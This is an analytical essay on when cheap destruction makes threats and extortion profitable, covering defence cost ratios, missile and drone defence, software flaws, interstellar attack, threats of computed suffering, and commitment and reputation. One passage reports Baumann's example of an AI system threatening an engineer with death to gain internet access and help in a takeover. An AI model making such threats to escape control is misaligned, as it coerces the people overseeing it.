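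*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) offers a more general argument for expecting cheaper destruction. New capabilities typically get cheaper over time, so small groups eventually gain access to what only large ones could once afford. But large groups get the newest technologies first, which gives them more options for defence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that very rapid technological progress will raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years, but notes that technology can also protect against catastrophes.

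As with computing, falling prices let more people make threats, but they raise the ratio only if weapons get cheaper faster than the things Bob wants to protect.

### Things that are hard to destroy

In Bostrom's story, the hardest thing to destroy is the knowledge of how to make the bomb. Once a few people have it, they pass it on, and even if everyone forgot it, somebody would discover it again. A poem or a vaccine recipe is just as hard to destroy, as long as enough people keep it.

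After September 11, for example, American officials said they would cut off Al Qaeda's money. Roth and colleagues concluded that doing so completely had been "essentially impossible", because the money came from many donors through charities, fund-raisers and couriers. The government gained more from following the money to find terrorists than from trying to stop it.

Some things survive because they come back quickly. A farmer who ploughs up a footpath across a field has to pay for the tractor every time, but people walking over it will restore the path within weeks at no cost.

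The protection that copies give is easy to calculate. Suppose Bob has family photographs worth $10,000 to him, and keeps *n* copies in different places. Alice must destroy them all, at a cost of *a* for each, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. He then loses the photographs with probability *p*ⁿ, and his expected loss for each dollar she spends is

*Vp*ⁿ/(*na*).

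With each copy Bob adds, Alice has to pay for another attack and is less likely to succeed in all of them, while Bob pays only for storage. The table assumes that each attack costs her $500 and each copy costs him $5.

| Copies | Bob's cost | Alice's cost | Loss per dollar if 90% of attacks succeed | Loss per dollar if 50% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | $500 | 18 | 10 |
| 2 | $10 | $1,000 | 8.1 | 2.5 |
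| 5 | $25 | $2,500 | 2.4 | 0.13 |
| 10 | $50 | $5,000 | 0.70 | 0.002 |

Alice can do slightly better by attacking one copy at a time and giving up after her first failure. With ten copies and a 90% success rate, this cuts her average cost to about $3,260 and raises the last figure in that column to 1.07. If her attacks never failed, Bob would need twenty copies, which would cost $100, to bring the ratio down to 1.

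Extra copies make something harder to destroy, while extra necessary parts make it easier to break. Suppose Alice makes five attacks, each with an independent 50% chance of success. If each attack targets a different part that the thing needs to work, she has a 97% chance of breaking it. If each targets a different copy, she has a 3% chance of destroying them all.

All of this depends on the copies being independent. If there is a 5% chance that Alice can steal one password that opens every copy, Bob's expected loss can't fall below $500 however many copies he makes. Malware that spreads from computer to computer, as NotPetya did, is especially dangerous because it can reach every backup on the same network, so ten backups there may be little better than one.

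Spreading people out protects them less well than copying protects files, because settlements aren't copies of each other, and the people in one that Alice destroys are gone. But a civilisation with a hundred separate settlements is much harder to wipe out than one with a single city, and Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that whole solar systems might be easier to defend than to attack. Bostrom notes that even if making one bomb were fairly easy, building hundreds and taking them to hundreds of cities undetected would still be "a formidable endeavor". He expects disaster in that case anyway, because hundreds of different people might each destroy one city. Dispersal therefore protects Bob much less against a hundred attackers than against Alice alone.

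### What makes something cheap to destroy

The cases and calculations point to several properties that make a valued thing cheap to destroy.

- It stays in one place that the attacker can find. The Russian bombers were parked on known airfields. Nuclear strategists, by contrast, widely believed during the Cold War that no first strike could eliminate a fleet of missile submarines.
- It fails when any one of its parts fails, and the parts have no spares.
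- Damage to it spreads without further effort. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium. Nobody there has ever seen a fire, but someone who made a little oxygen and an intense spark could start one that consumed everything in its path.
- It has no copies, or a single attack can reach them all.
- Restoring it takes a long time or is impossible. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, the Tu-95MS bombers still in service were probably built in the mid-1980s. If no factory can make another, the owner can't limit the loss to the price of a replacement.

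A person has nearly all of these properties. The body is in one place, depends on several organs at once, and can't be backed up or rebuilt, and an infection can spread through it. So Bob is much more exposed to threats of destruction if he cares about particular people than if he cares about preserving what they know.

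## Whether attacking is cheaper than defending

Bob can spend money on stopping Alice instead of paying her. Whether he should do so depends on the attack-defence cost ratio, which is the amount a defender must spend to cancel each dollar of an attacker's spending. The ratio is 0.1 if a $50 lock stops Alice's $500 button, and 4 if the lock costs $2,000.

Scholars of war usually invert this ratio. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an invader needs $3 million to beat $1 million of defences, their figure is 3 and the attack-defence cost ratio is 1/3. The theory behind this measure, which goes back to the political scientist Robert Jervis, predicts that arms races intensify and war becomes more likely as attacking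 gets easier (Cunningham 2025, *Offense-Defense Balance*).

Paul Nitze, Ronald Reagan's senior adviser on arms control, made the attack-defence cost ratio a test for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to shoot down nuclear missiles. He said missile defences had to be feasible, able to survive an attack and "cost-effective at the margin", as Arms Control Wonk (2010) recounts. According to a press clipping in the Reagan Library, the third condition meant that overwhelming the defence had to cost the Soviets more than maintaining it cost the United States. The test compared the cost of the next missile with that of the next interceptor, whatever the first ones had cost.

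### What defence does to the price of a threat

Suppose Bob's defences stop a share *p* of attacks, and an attack costs Alice the same whether or not it succeeds. If she spends *x*, the expected harm falls from *kx* to (1 − *p*)*kx*. The cost ratio therefore falls by the factor 1 − *p*, and the Nash transfer becomes

((1 − *p*)*k* − 1)*x*/2.

The table works this out for Alice's $500 button, with *k* at 20.

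| Share of attacks stopped | Effective *k* | Most Bob would pay | Nash transfer | Refusal rate above which no demand pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | $10,000 | $4,750 | 95% |
| 50% | 10 | $5,000 | $2,250 | 91% |
| 90% | 2 | $1,000 | $250 | 67% |
| 95% | 1 | $500 | $0 | 50% |
| 99% | 0.2 | $100 | $0 | 17% |

In Nash's model, Bob removes Alice's leverage if he stops at least a share 1 − 1/*k* of her attacks. That share rises as harm gets cheaper, from two thirds at *k* = 3 to almost 99% at *k* = 99. If he stopped only 90% at *k* = 99, she could still get $4.45 for every dollar she threatens to spend.

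Defence can also limit the price before Bob has bought any. Let *m* be the attack-defence cost ratio. If he can cancel Alice's attack for *mx*, he won't pay her more than that, so

maximum payment = the smaller of *kx* and *mx*.

With *m* at 4, Alice's $500 threat is worth at most $2,000 instead of $10,000, provided Bob has time to put the defence in place after hearing the threat. Nitze would have rejected this defence because it costs four times as much as the attack, but Bob should still buy it if Alice demands $3,000. Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, objects to treating the cost test as the most important of Nitze's three. This example gives some support to that view, because what a defence protects can be worth far more than either side spends.

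Nitze's test matters more when the attacker can keep adding to the attack. If the two sides are equally rich and *m* is above 1, the defender runs out of money first. A richer defender can hold out longer. Suppose again that Alice has 2% of the world's resources and Bob has 98%. If Alice spends everything on attacks and *m* is 10, Bob can cancel them all with 20% of the world's resources. That is a large loss, but in Nash's model with *k* = 99, she could have claimed everything he owned.

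Defences can also help people who make threats. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance, Pt. 1* argues that technologies have no fixed balance between attack and defence, and that defensive ones such as anti-ballistic missiles can be very destabilising. For example, if Alice has anti-ballistic missiles, she has less to fear from Bob's retaliation and can threaten him more freely.

### How the balance shifts as both sides spend more

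A single ratio of attack costs to defense costs can mislead because it may change with the size of the conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both sides increase their spending in the same proportion. They find that the increase often favors attackers when spending is low and defenders when it is high.

In rough outline, their invasion model has a border with ten bridges, each with room for 1,000 soldiers on each side. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so he spreads his army evenly. The attacker fills as many bridges as she can and loses two soldiers for every defender she meets.

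When each side has 1,000 soldiers, the attacker sends all of hers across one bridge, meets 100 defenders and loses 200 soldiers, so 800 get through. The number who get through rises to 1,200 when each side has 2,000 or 3,000 soldiers, falls back to 800 at 4,000, and drops to zero at 5,000, because every bridge then has the 500 defenders needed to stop a full column.

Garfinkel and Dafoe use two campaigns from the Second World War to show that the balance between attack and defence can depend on how much both sides invest. France's Maginot Line didn't cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany invaded through the gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have been able to close it. In 1944 the Allies used disinformation to make Germany spread its troops along the French coast before the Normandy landings. Germany could have guarded every plausible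 beach more easily if both sides had had much larger armies, but if both armies had been much smaller, the Allies might have landed too few soldiers to achieve anything.

They give four conditions that together produce this pattern:

- A fully defended point is safe.
- With enough money, the defender can fully defend every point.
- With less money, the defender leaves gaps that the attacker can use.
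- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, but one breakthrough is enough to do real damage.

The second condition decides most of the cases below. Bob can close all the gaps only if their number is limited and money is enough to close each one.

### Missiles and drones

Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the second condition. A wall of interceptors around a ship would be hard to build because they would get in each other's way and might destroy each other. Without such a wall, each interceptor has some chance of missing. If the attacker fires *A* missiles, the defender fires *D* interceptors at them, each interceptor hits with probability *P*, and each surviving missile hits its target with probability *Q*, the expected number of hits is

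*QA*(1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*).

Suppose *P*, the chance that one interceptor destroys its target, is 80%. Suppose also that every surviving missile hits and that the defender fires two interceptors at each missile. Ten missiles then produce 0.4 hits on average, and a hundred produce 4, even though the defender fires 200 interceptors instead of 20. To keep the average at 0.4 against a hundred missiles, the defender would need about 360 interceptors, 18 times as many as against ten.

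Official estimates for United States missile defence show how expensive defending can become. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national system that he later named Golden Dome. He said it would cost $175 billion, and its director, General Michael Guetlein, has since raised the figure to $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (May 2026) puts the cost of a system that fits the order at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

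Most of that money would go on interceptors in orbit, which would try to hit missiles in the first three to five minutes of flight. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost Estimate*, CBO's system has 7,800 of them, costing an average of $22 million each, and together they could engage ten missiles launched at once. If each missile needs two shots, only 20 interceptors have to be in the right place, but the other 7,780 may be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. Air resistance also drags them down after about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take roughly 30,000.

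This layer alone would cost $743 billion, or about $74 billion for each missile it could engage in a single wave. Even if each missile cost $1 billion including upkeep, which is a deliberately high guess, the attack-defence cost ratio would be about 74.

That is an average, whereas Nitze's test concerns the next missile. The next one probably costs about as much to stop as the others, because each missile added to the wave requires keeping two more interceptors within reach of it at all times. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* estimates that defending against an attack with 50 to 100 missiles would require thousands or tens of thousands of interceptors. The attacker can also use countermeasures, and Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, consider highly effective ones to be within easy reach of Russia and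 China. They also show that a constellation's size depends heavily on how long the enemy's missiles burn. A missile that burns out sooner leaves the interceptors less time to arrive, so more of them have to be nearby.

Cheaper rockets have helped missile defense less than one might expect. C4ISRNET's *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025) describes the studies from 2004 and 2012 that CBO relied on for its 2025 estimate. Their estimates ranged from $264 billion for 1,300 interceptors to $831 billion for 2,000, with launches making up roughly two fifths of the cost. CBO's 2026 estimate assumes launch prices more than 40 times lower, at $500 per kilogram, so launches make up less than 5% of the interceptors' cost. Each interceptor kept in orbit for 20 years now costs about $95 million, down from $200 million or more, but CBO's new system has several times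 as many of them.

The real system may be smaller than CBO's version. David Mosher of CBO told senators on 29 September 2026 that his office "did not estimate the cost of [the DOD] system at all", MeriTalk's *Sen King* reports. Guetlein says the trillion-dollar projections assume a different design. According to Defense One (2026), he has also said the Pentagon won't build the orbital interceptors if they prove unaffordable, and without them CBO's version would cost $448 billion. CBO doesn't expect its system to stop a full attack by Russia or China, and thinks smaller enemies might respond by building more missiles.

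People have argued about these ratios since the 1980s. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* mentions a Soviet claim that countermeasures would cost only 1% to 2% as much as Reagan's missile defence system, which would make the defence 50 to 100 times as expensive as the countermeasures. The Soviets had reason to exaggerate. The foundation thought cost was no longer a sound reason to oppose missile defence, because technology and tactics keep changing.

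Drones create a similar problem at lower prices. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that a drone costs $40,000 and the defender fires two $4 million missiles at it. The defender spends 200 times as much as the attacker. If two $20,000 interceptor drones can stop it instead, both sides spend the same amount. Guetlein told senators in April that using multimillion-dollar interceptors against cheaper threats can't work in the long run, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*. His plan puts cheaper technology, such as directed-energy weapons, in a second stage due in 2035.

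Garfinkel and Dafoe are more hopeful about defence against drones than against missiles. Defending drones can hover, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn, so they might eventually fill the air around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain, and expect larger swarms to help attackers at first.

Cheap drones can also make an invasion more expensive. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda argue that drones could help Taiwan by wearing down Chinese forces and complicating their supply lines, as long as Taiwan can buy them cheaply, keep producing them and deal with China's own. Whether cheap drones favour attack therefore depends partly on which side has to cross open water.

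### Flaws in software

A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the software's makers and users don't. Garfinkel and Dafoe's second model treats attack and defence as a race to find such flaws. If a system has *N* flaws, and the attacker finds *A* of them at random while the defender finds and fixes *D*, the attacker can expect to end up with

*A*(*N* − *D*)/*N*

zero-days. This formula also gives the attack-defence cost ratio at the margin. An extra unit of searching gives the attacker (*N* − *D*)/*N* more zero-days, while an extra unit of defence removes *A*/*N* of them. The defender therefore needs about (*N* − *D*)/*A* units to cancel one of the attacker's. The table assumes a hundred flaws and equal effort on both sides.

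| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attacker can expect | Attack-defence cost ratio at the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 | 1 |
| 90 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The defence passes Nitze's test once both sides find more than half of the flaws, but Bob can still be far from safe. When both sides find 90%, the attacker has nine zero-days, and a few can be enough. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four.

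Better AI tools for finding flaws act like extra effort by both sides. According to a summary in War on the Rocks, the defender will eventually discover every flaw and leave the attacker nothing to exploit. In the shorter run, the same tools may help attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who argued that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders find, so finding more does little to protect anyone. His conclusion holds in their model when both sides find few flaws, but not when they find most of them.

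Different automated tools might also tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this would help the defender, since a flaw that both sides find is no longer a zero-day. If the defender has already fixed every flaw the attacker finds, the attacker gains nothing by searching, even if hundreds of other flaws remain.

The largest weakness in the hopeful story is that finding a flaw doesn't fix it. Suppose both sides find all hundred flaws, but Bob has repaired only 80 when Alice attacks. She can still use the other 20. Hospitals that can't switch off their machines and people who ignore updates may stay exposed in this way. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. If programmers add them faster than defenders find and repair them, the number of unrepaired flaws keeps growing. AI could help Bob by writing and testing repairs, but it may also write much of the new code.

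### Disease

Garfinkel and Dafoe list attacks with pathogens as a topic for future work and don't say which side would gain from more spending. Their four conditions suggest where defence might have an advantage. Protective equipment and clean indoor air work against many diseases, so people can prepare them before knowing which one they will face. Vaccines usually protect against one disease, so their value in an emergency depends on how early someone detects it and how quickly factories can make enough doses.

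Gaps in protection are especially dangerous with disease, since an infection that starts in one unprotected place can spread to others. But defenders can shrink an outbreak without protecting everyone perfectly, as long as each infected person passes the disease to fewer than one other on average. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance, Pt. 1* is sceptical about defensive technology but treats biotechnology as a partial exception. It considers some efforts to speed up defences very promising, but only if they are carried out carefully, at sufficient scale and with attention to the institutions that would have to use them.

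None of this establishes how much defending costs relative to attacking. A stockpile of masks might cost far more than an attack and still be an excellent purchase, because it would also help in natural epidemics.

### Conflict between star systems

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that if civilisations spread to other stars, distance would favour the defender. The calculations here test that suggestion using ordinary physics.

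Suppose Alice lives ten light years from Bob and launches a one-tonne projectile at one of his planets. He can't see the launch until its light reaches him ten years later, and the projectile is approaching all that time.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Travel time | Longest possible warning | Energy of the projectile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 years | 10 years | 3,300 megatonnes of TNT |
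| 90% | 11.1 years | 13 months | 28,000 megatonnes |
| 99% | 10.1 years | 37 days | 131,000 megatonnes |

A faster attack does more damage and leaves less time to respond, but it also takes more energy. Even with a perfect engine, the fastest projectile in the table would need about five years of the world's present electricity production. That requirement alone probably won't protect Bob, because the Sun gives off that much energy in less than two millionths of a second, and someone who could capture a small part of a star's output could launch many such projectiles.

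Distance helps him in other ways. Alice's latest picture of his system is already ten years old when she launches, and her projectile needs more than ten years to arrive. A planet's orbit is easy to predict, but a space station can move. If the station gets 13 months' warning and immediately changes its speed by one metre per second, it will be 35,000 kilometres from where she aimed, and she will miss unless the projectile can steer.

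The projectile's speed also makes it vulnerable. If it hits a gram of dust at 90% of light speed, the collision releases as much energy as 28,000 tonnes of TNT. Bob could put clouds of dust in its path, and if the collision happened far enough out, most of the fragments would miss the planet. But he has to know the direction of the attack or cover every direction. Alice can launch a thousand projectiles at one planet, while help from Bob's other settlements may take years to arrive.

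If an attacker wants to capture planets instead of wrecking them, its ships have to slow down before they arrive, which takes more energy and gives the defender more time to prepare. The attacker may therefore have the advantage in destroying a single planet, while the defender may have it in resisting conquest. The defender may also have the advantage when the attacker wants to destroy a whole civilisation, because the civilisation is dispersed.

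### Harm inside the threatener's own territory

All of these defences depend on something having to reach Bob, such as an army crossing his border, a missile hitting his city, or malware getting into his computers. But if Alice threatens to mistreat animals in her own barn or run suffering minds on her own computers, nothing has to reach him, so *p* stays at zero even if he covers his land with interceptors.

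To stop Alice, Bob has to enter her territory, so he becomes the attacker. By a long-standing rule of thumb, a ground force needs about three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. The same advantage that helps Bob defend his cities against Alice therefore makes it harder for him to rescue her victims. In the example with ten bridges, armies of 5,000 each would make the two countries safe from each other. When defence is easy, threats of destruction are weak, but threats of new suffering are hard to stop.

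Guards cost Alice money that she could have spent on the threat. If she spends half of her 2% of the world's resources on protection, she can threaten only half as much harm, and at *k* = 99 the Nash transfer falls from 98% of the world's resources to 49%. Within a single country, guards would be hopeless, since Bob could send police with 98 times their budget. If she were ten light years away from him, she might not need many guards, because a rescue fleet travelling at a tenth of light speed would take a hundred years to arrive, and she could see it coming for up to ninety of those years.

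Bob can sometimes stop her without conquering her. If he thinks the victims would be better off dead than suffering, he could destroy her computers from a distance, which is easier than capturing them. If the computers are on a network, zero-days would work as well for him as they do for her. He could also refuse to sell her chips. But he first has to find the computers, and a program that runs much faster than a brain could inflict centuries of suffering before anything he launched arrived.

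## When a cheap threat is believed and when it is refused

Being able to do harm cheaply helps Alice only if Bob believes she would carry out her threat after he refuses, when doing so would gain her nothing. A high *k* reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If $10,000 of harm cost her only $1, she might do it out of irritation alone, but she would still have nothing to gain.

### How a threatener makes herself believed

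Announcing a threat is weak evidence that it will be carried out. Governments sometimes bluff, and Schelling notes in *The Art of Commitment* that they also make sincere threats and then change their minds. For Bob to believe her threat, Alice needs a reason to press the button that will still hold after he refuses.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling suggests several ways to make the threat believable. She can sign a contract with a third party that penalises her for backing down, or hand the threat to an agent who is paid only for carrying it out. She can also stake her reputation on following through. Failing that, she can pretend that pressing the button would hurt her less than it really would, or that she is too vengeful to care.

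A penalty for backing down commits Alice to a threat only if it is larger than the cost of carrying the threat out, so she needs a smaller penalty when harm is cheap. To commit herself to $10,000 of harm, she has to put slightly more than $500 at stake when *k* is 20, but more than $10,000 when *k* is 1.

The terms of the threat have to be exact. After a refusal, both sides would prefer to drop the matter, so any loophole that Bob can see makes the threat less believable. "I'll make you sorry" leaves Alice much more room to change her mind than "A thousand copies of this program will start at noon on Friday."

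A threatener can also carry out a threat in small steps. Schelling remarks that shutting off the utilities removes tenants more easily than threatening to evict them by force. Alice's button is all or nothing, but if an hour of computed suffering costs a few dollars, she could run one suffering mind, then ten, then a hundred, showing at each step that she means it.

This doesn't work for harm far in the future. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an AI system demands that an engineer connect it to the internet, and threatens to kill him if it later takes over the world without his help. Baumann finds it unclear whether the system could make this threat credible, since after taking over it would have no reason to carry it out.

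Some methods of commitment can also cause accidents. Schelling imagines a driver who speeds up and threatens to crash unless a hitchhiker throws away his gun. They may crash before the hitchhiker has time to obey. If Alice sets a machine to do $10,000 of harm unless Bob pays, and the machine has a 5% chance of going off even if he pays, the most he should pay falls from $10,000 to $9,500.

### One extortionist and twenty targets

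A reputation for carrying out threats is more useful when other people are watching. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, another essay by Armstrong, describes an extortionist with twenty targets. If one resists, she carries out her threat against him, and the other nineteen learn that she is serious. Armstrong thinks she might even want one target to resist. She would have to carry out one punishment, but she would get full compliance from nineteen people instead of grudging partial compliance from all twenty.

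Pressing the button after the first refusal costs Alice $500. If the other nineteen then pay $1,000 each, she ends up $18,500 ahead. If she does nothing and they all conclude that she was bluffing, she gets nothing. Pressing the button leaves her ahead even if only one of them pays as a result.

This is bad for someone who never gives in. If he and Alice were the only people around, she would gain nothing by punishing him, so she would have no reason to threaten him. With nineteen others watching, she may threaten him even though she knows he will refuse, because punishing him can frighten the others into giving in.

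The end of the list poses a puzzle. When Alice reaches the twentieth target, there are no later targets for her to influence by punishing him, so he can safely refuse. The nineteenth target knows that the twentieth will refuse whatever Alice does, so punishing the nineteenth would also achieve nothing. The same reasoning applies to each earlier target, back to the first, so Alice collects nothing from anyone.

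Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, studied the same puzzle in Selten's model of a chain store that faces one competitor after another. They found that a little doubt about a player's motives is enough to make a reputation for toughness valuable again.

Suppose one extortionist in 500 is a sadist who always presses the button. The last of the twenty targets loses $10,000 if Alice presses it, so he pays her $1,000 if he thinks the chance of that is above 10%. Even if Alice is not a sadist, she can gain by acting like one with the second-to-last target, because the last target may then believe she is. The second-to-last target therefore has more to fear, and in a model like Kreps and Wilson's he pays if the chance that she is a sadist is above 1%. The target before him pays if it is above 0.1%. One in 500 is 0.2%, so the first eighteen targets pay. If pressing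 the button still cost Alice $500 but did $50,000 of harm, the first nineteen would pay.

Armstrong contrasts extortion with brinksmanship, his term for threatening to wreck a deal that would benefit both sides. A reputation for brinksmanship drives away future partners, who can deal with someone else, but an extortionist's targets don't have that choice. In the discussion under the essay, a retailer so large that small suppliers can't survive without it is described as closer to an extortionist, since the suppliers can't walk away either.

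Baumann is less sure that ruthlessness benefits the person making threats. It may earn a mafia boss respect, but it also makes other people less willing to cooperate. He expects the effects on reputation to hurt the threatener in most cases, though he considers this far from clear.

### Why threaten pain instead of offering pleasure?

The comments under *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* left this question open. Schelling answers most of it. Someone who makes a promise has to keep it if it works, while someone who makes a threat has to carry it out only if it doesn't work.

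Suppose *k* is 1, so Alice can spend $500 on something Bob values at $500 or on something he would pay $500 to avoid. She can't profit from an offer, because he will pay at most $500, which only covers her costs. But if she demands $400 not to do the harm, 80% of targets pay, and she carries out the threat against the rest, she makes an average of 0.8 × $400 − 0.2 × $500, or $220, per attempt.

More generally, suppose that she asks a price *D*, that the harm or the good costs her *x*, and that a share *a* of people agree. The threat earns *aD* − (1 − *a*)*x* on average, while the offer earns *a*(*D* − *x*). The difference is

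(2*a* − 1)*x*,

so the threat earns more whenever over half of the targets agree, whatever the price. (Nash's model made threats and favours equally profitable because Bob could use the cost of a failed threat to bargain Alice down.)

Threats also require less money in reserve than promises. If Alice has $5,000 and hasn't received any payments yet, she can keep ten $500 promises. With the same money, she can threaten fifty people and still carry out every threat that fails, as long as no more than ten refuse.

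A threat can work even when carrying it out would hurt Alice more than Bob. In one of Schelling's examples, a driver threatens to smash an old car with a new one, and the threat may succeed if the other driver believes it. If *k* is 0.5, Alice spends $500 to do only $250 of harm, but she could demand almost $250 and would make money if fewer than a third of targets refused.

Threats lose their advantage over offers if people refuse them much more often. People have good reason to do so, because accepting a fair offer brings Bob more offers, while paying Alice brings him more threats. Suppose Alice can spend $500 to do Bob either $1,500 of good or $1,500 of harm, and she asks for $1,000 either way. If 90% of people accept the offer, she makes an average of $450 per attempt. If only 40% give in to the threat and she carries it out against the rest, she makes an average of $100.

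### The case for refusing

Since a failed threat costs Alice money, Bob may be able to protect himself by always refusing to pay. If she predicts that he will refuse and has nobody else to impress, she has no reason to threaten him. Schelling stresses that Bob has to show his stubbornness before she commits herself, because afterwards it only guarantees the harm. Bob might announce publicly that he never pays, so that paying would damage his credibility.

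But when refusal fails to prevent a threat, it can be very expensive. Suppose that Bob would otherwise pay every $1,000 demand, and that each threat he refuses ends in $10,000 of harm. A policy of refusal then leaves him better off only if it prevents more than 90% of threats. In general, the share it has to prevent is

1 − *D*/(*kx*).

In the table, Alice demands $1,000, and carrying out the threat would cost her $500. The last column comes from the earlier refusal formula, assuming she can demand as much as the target would pay.

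| *k* | Share of threats that refusing must prevent | Refusal rate above which no demand pays |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 75% |
| 20 | 90% | 95% |
| 99 | 98% | 99% |

Cheap harm therefore weakens this defence in two ways: Bob needs his policy to work almost every time, and making threats can still be worthwhile for Alice even if nearly everyone refuses.

Alice doesn't need to make the largest possible demand to take advantage of this. Her $1,000 demand stops being profitable when more than two thirds of targets refuse, because pressing the button costs her $500 each time. Schelling's solution is to threaten a chance of harm instead of a certainty. If Alice commits to pressing the button with a probability of just over 10%, Bob's expected loss from refusing is slightly more than $1,000, so he should still pay. But each refusal now costs her only about $50 on average, so she breaks even when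 about 95% of targets refuse.

Put in terms of *k*, Schelling's condition for such a threat to be worth making is

*q*/(1 − *q*) < *k*,

where *q* is the refusal rate. This is the limit that previously applied only to the largest demands. It depends on his assumption that shrinking the threat doesn't lead more people to refuse, which he admits is a somewhat special one. A smaller threat does make refusal less costly. If Bob loses hardly more by refusing than by paying, his policy is worthwhile even if it prevents only a few threats.

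### When both sides try to commit first

Alice can try to commit herself before Bob does. If he announces his policy after she has set a machine to press the button, he is too late. If he announces it first and she knows about it, setting the machine is pointless. The worst case is when both commit without knowing what the other has done. If each does so half the time, independently, the threat is carried out in a quarter of their encounters.

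Even if the threatener and the target know more about each other, it might still be unclear which of them will give in. Baumann imagines two agents that can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee a refusal and give up, but Baumann finds it just as plausible that the threatener commits in a way the target can verify, and the target foresees this and gives in. He concludes that even this special case has no obvious solution, and that it isn't clear which side benefits when both get better at prediction.

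Being bad at prediction can even be an advantage. If Bob can predict Alice but she can't predict him, he can see that she is committed to her threat, but she can't see that he is committed to refusing, so she has no reason to back down. A comment under another of Baumann's essays, *Research priorities for preventing threats*, describes how Alice could create this situation deliberately, by declining to read Bob's code and threatening him whatever it contains. Bob can do the same by refusing without checking whether she has committed herself.

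The essay also raises the possibility that perfect predictors would never carry out threats. If Alice foresaw a refusal, she wouldn't make the threat, and if she foresaw a payment, she wouldn't need to carry it out. This would prevent the suffering, though Bob might still lose his money. The argument assumes that Alice has no other targets to impress.

Whether a threat works also depends on how the agents make decisions. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses whichever act has the best effects from now on. If Alice follows this theory, she won't press the button after a refusal, so Bob may be able to ignore her unless she has set up something that forces her to press it. But Bob will pay once a threat is credible enough if he follows the theory himself.

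An updateless agent instead follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its own situation. Such an agent might ignore any evidence that a threat is credible. It might also refuse to threaten anyone, because it could just as easily have been the target. Baumann thinks this argument against making threats holds only if the agent's decisions are correlated strongly enough with those of other agents.

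### What each side can check

Bob wants evidence that Alice can do the harm, but giving it may weaken her position. Schelling notes that proving a weapon works can help the other side build a defence against it. If Alice shows Bob her computers, he may learn where to send the police. A demonstration of the harm would be more convincing, but it would cause some of the suffering Bob wants to prevent, so he may not want to ask for one.

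Computed suffering is also easy to fake. If Bob can't tell whether a program feels anything, Alice can run one that only prints cries for help. If he refuses to pay, she can run another fake and tell everyone she carried out her threat. As long as people believe her, she spends almost nothing when a victim refuses. But if Bob comes to think 80% of such threats are fake, the most he will pay to prevent $10,000 of harm falls to $2,000.

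It's even harder to prove that the harm will stop. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner, but neither can find a way to guarantee the prisoner's silence. Alice has a similar problem. She could delete her program in front of Bob but keep a copy, and his $1,000 would pay for two more $500 threats.

Paying in instalments would limit Bob's risk. Schelling describes two parties who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each may be tempted to cheat, but if they split the sum into many small contributions, neither has to risk more than one contribution. If Bob pays $10 a week for 100 weeks, he can stop as soon as Alice breaks her word. However, he has to be able to tell when she does, and the arrangement gives her a reason to keep her computers ready.

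Alice also has to check that Bob has complied. A secret ballot protects voters from coercion because they can't prove how they voted. Payments of money are easy to verify, but other concessions may not be. Baumann notes that threats are less attractive when a target can pretend to give in and secretly sabotage what the threatener wanted. A target could also hide what it cares about, although this is difficult for anyone who campaigns publicly against cruelty.

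Bob could try to avoid hearing the threat. Schelling points out that a racketeer can't sell protection to someone who is never at home. He even suggests a law, perhaps impractical, that would confine a kidnapped person's friends and relatives so that the kidnapper couldn't contact them. Being hard to reach would be less useful against Alice, who can post her demand online and wait for the news to reach Bob.

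### When there are several threateners

Whether punishing a refusal is worthwhile depends on how many threateners and targets there are. Armstrong considers four cases.

| | One target | Many targets |
|---|---|---|
| One threatener | No clear best strategy, as between the Cold War superpowers | Extortion is effective and hard to resist |
| Many threateners | The target has strong reasons to refuse | Hard to predict, with several possible stable outcomes |

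Suppose twenty people could each threaten Bob with $10,000 of new suffering, and each wants $1,000. Paying them all would cost him $20,000. If he refuses the first and she carries out her threat, he loses $10,000, but he comes out ahead if this convinces the other nineteen that he won't pay. If *k* were 99 instead of 20, the first refusal could cost him $49,500, and refusing would be worthwhile only if he expected at least fifty threateners.

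Armstrong thinks the first threatener would have no incentive to carry out her threat, because there are no other targets to impress. She might still hope to frighten Bob into paying next time. But her rivals would benefit from his fear as much as she would, without having had to punish him, so each threatener would rather leave the punishment to someone else.

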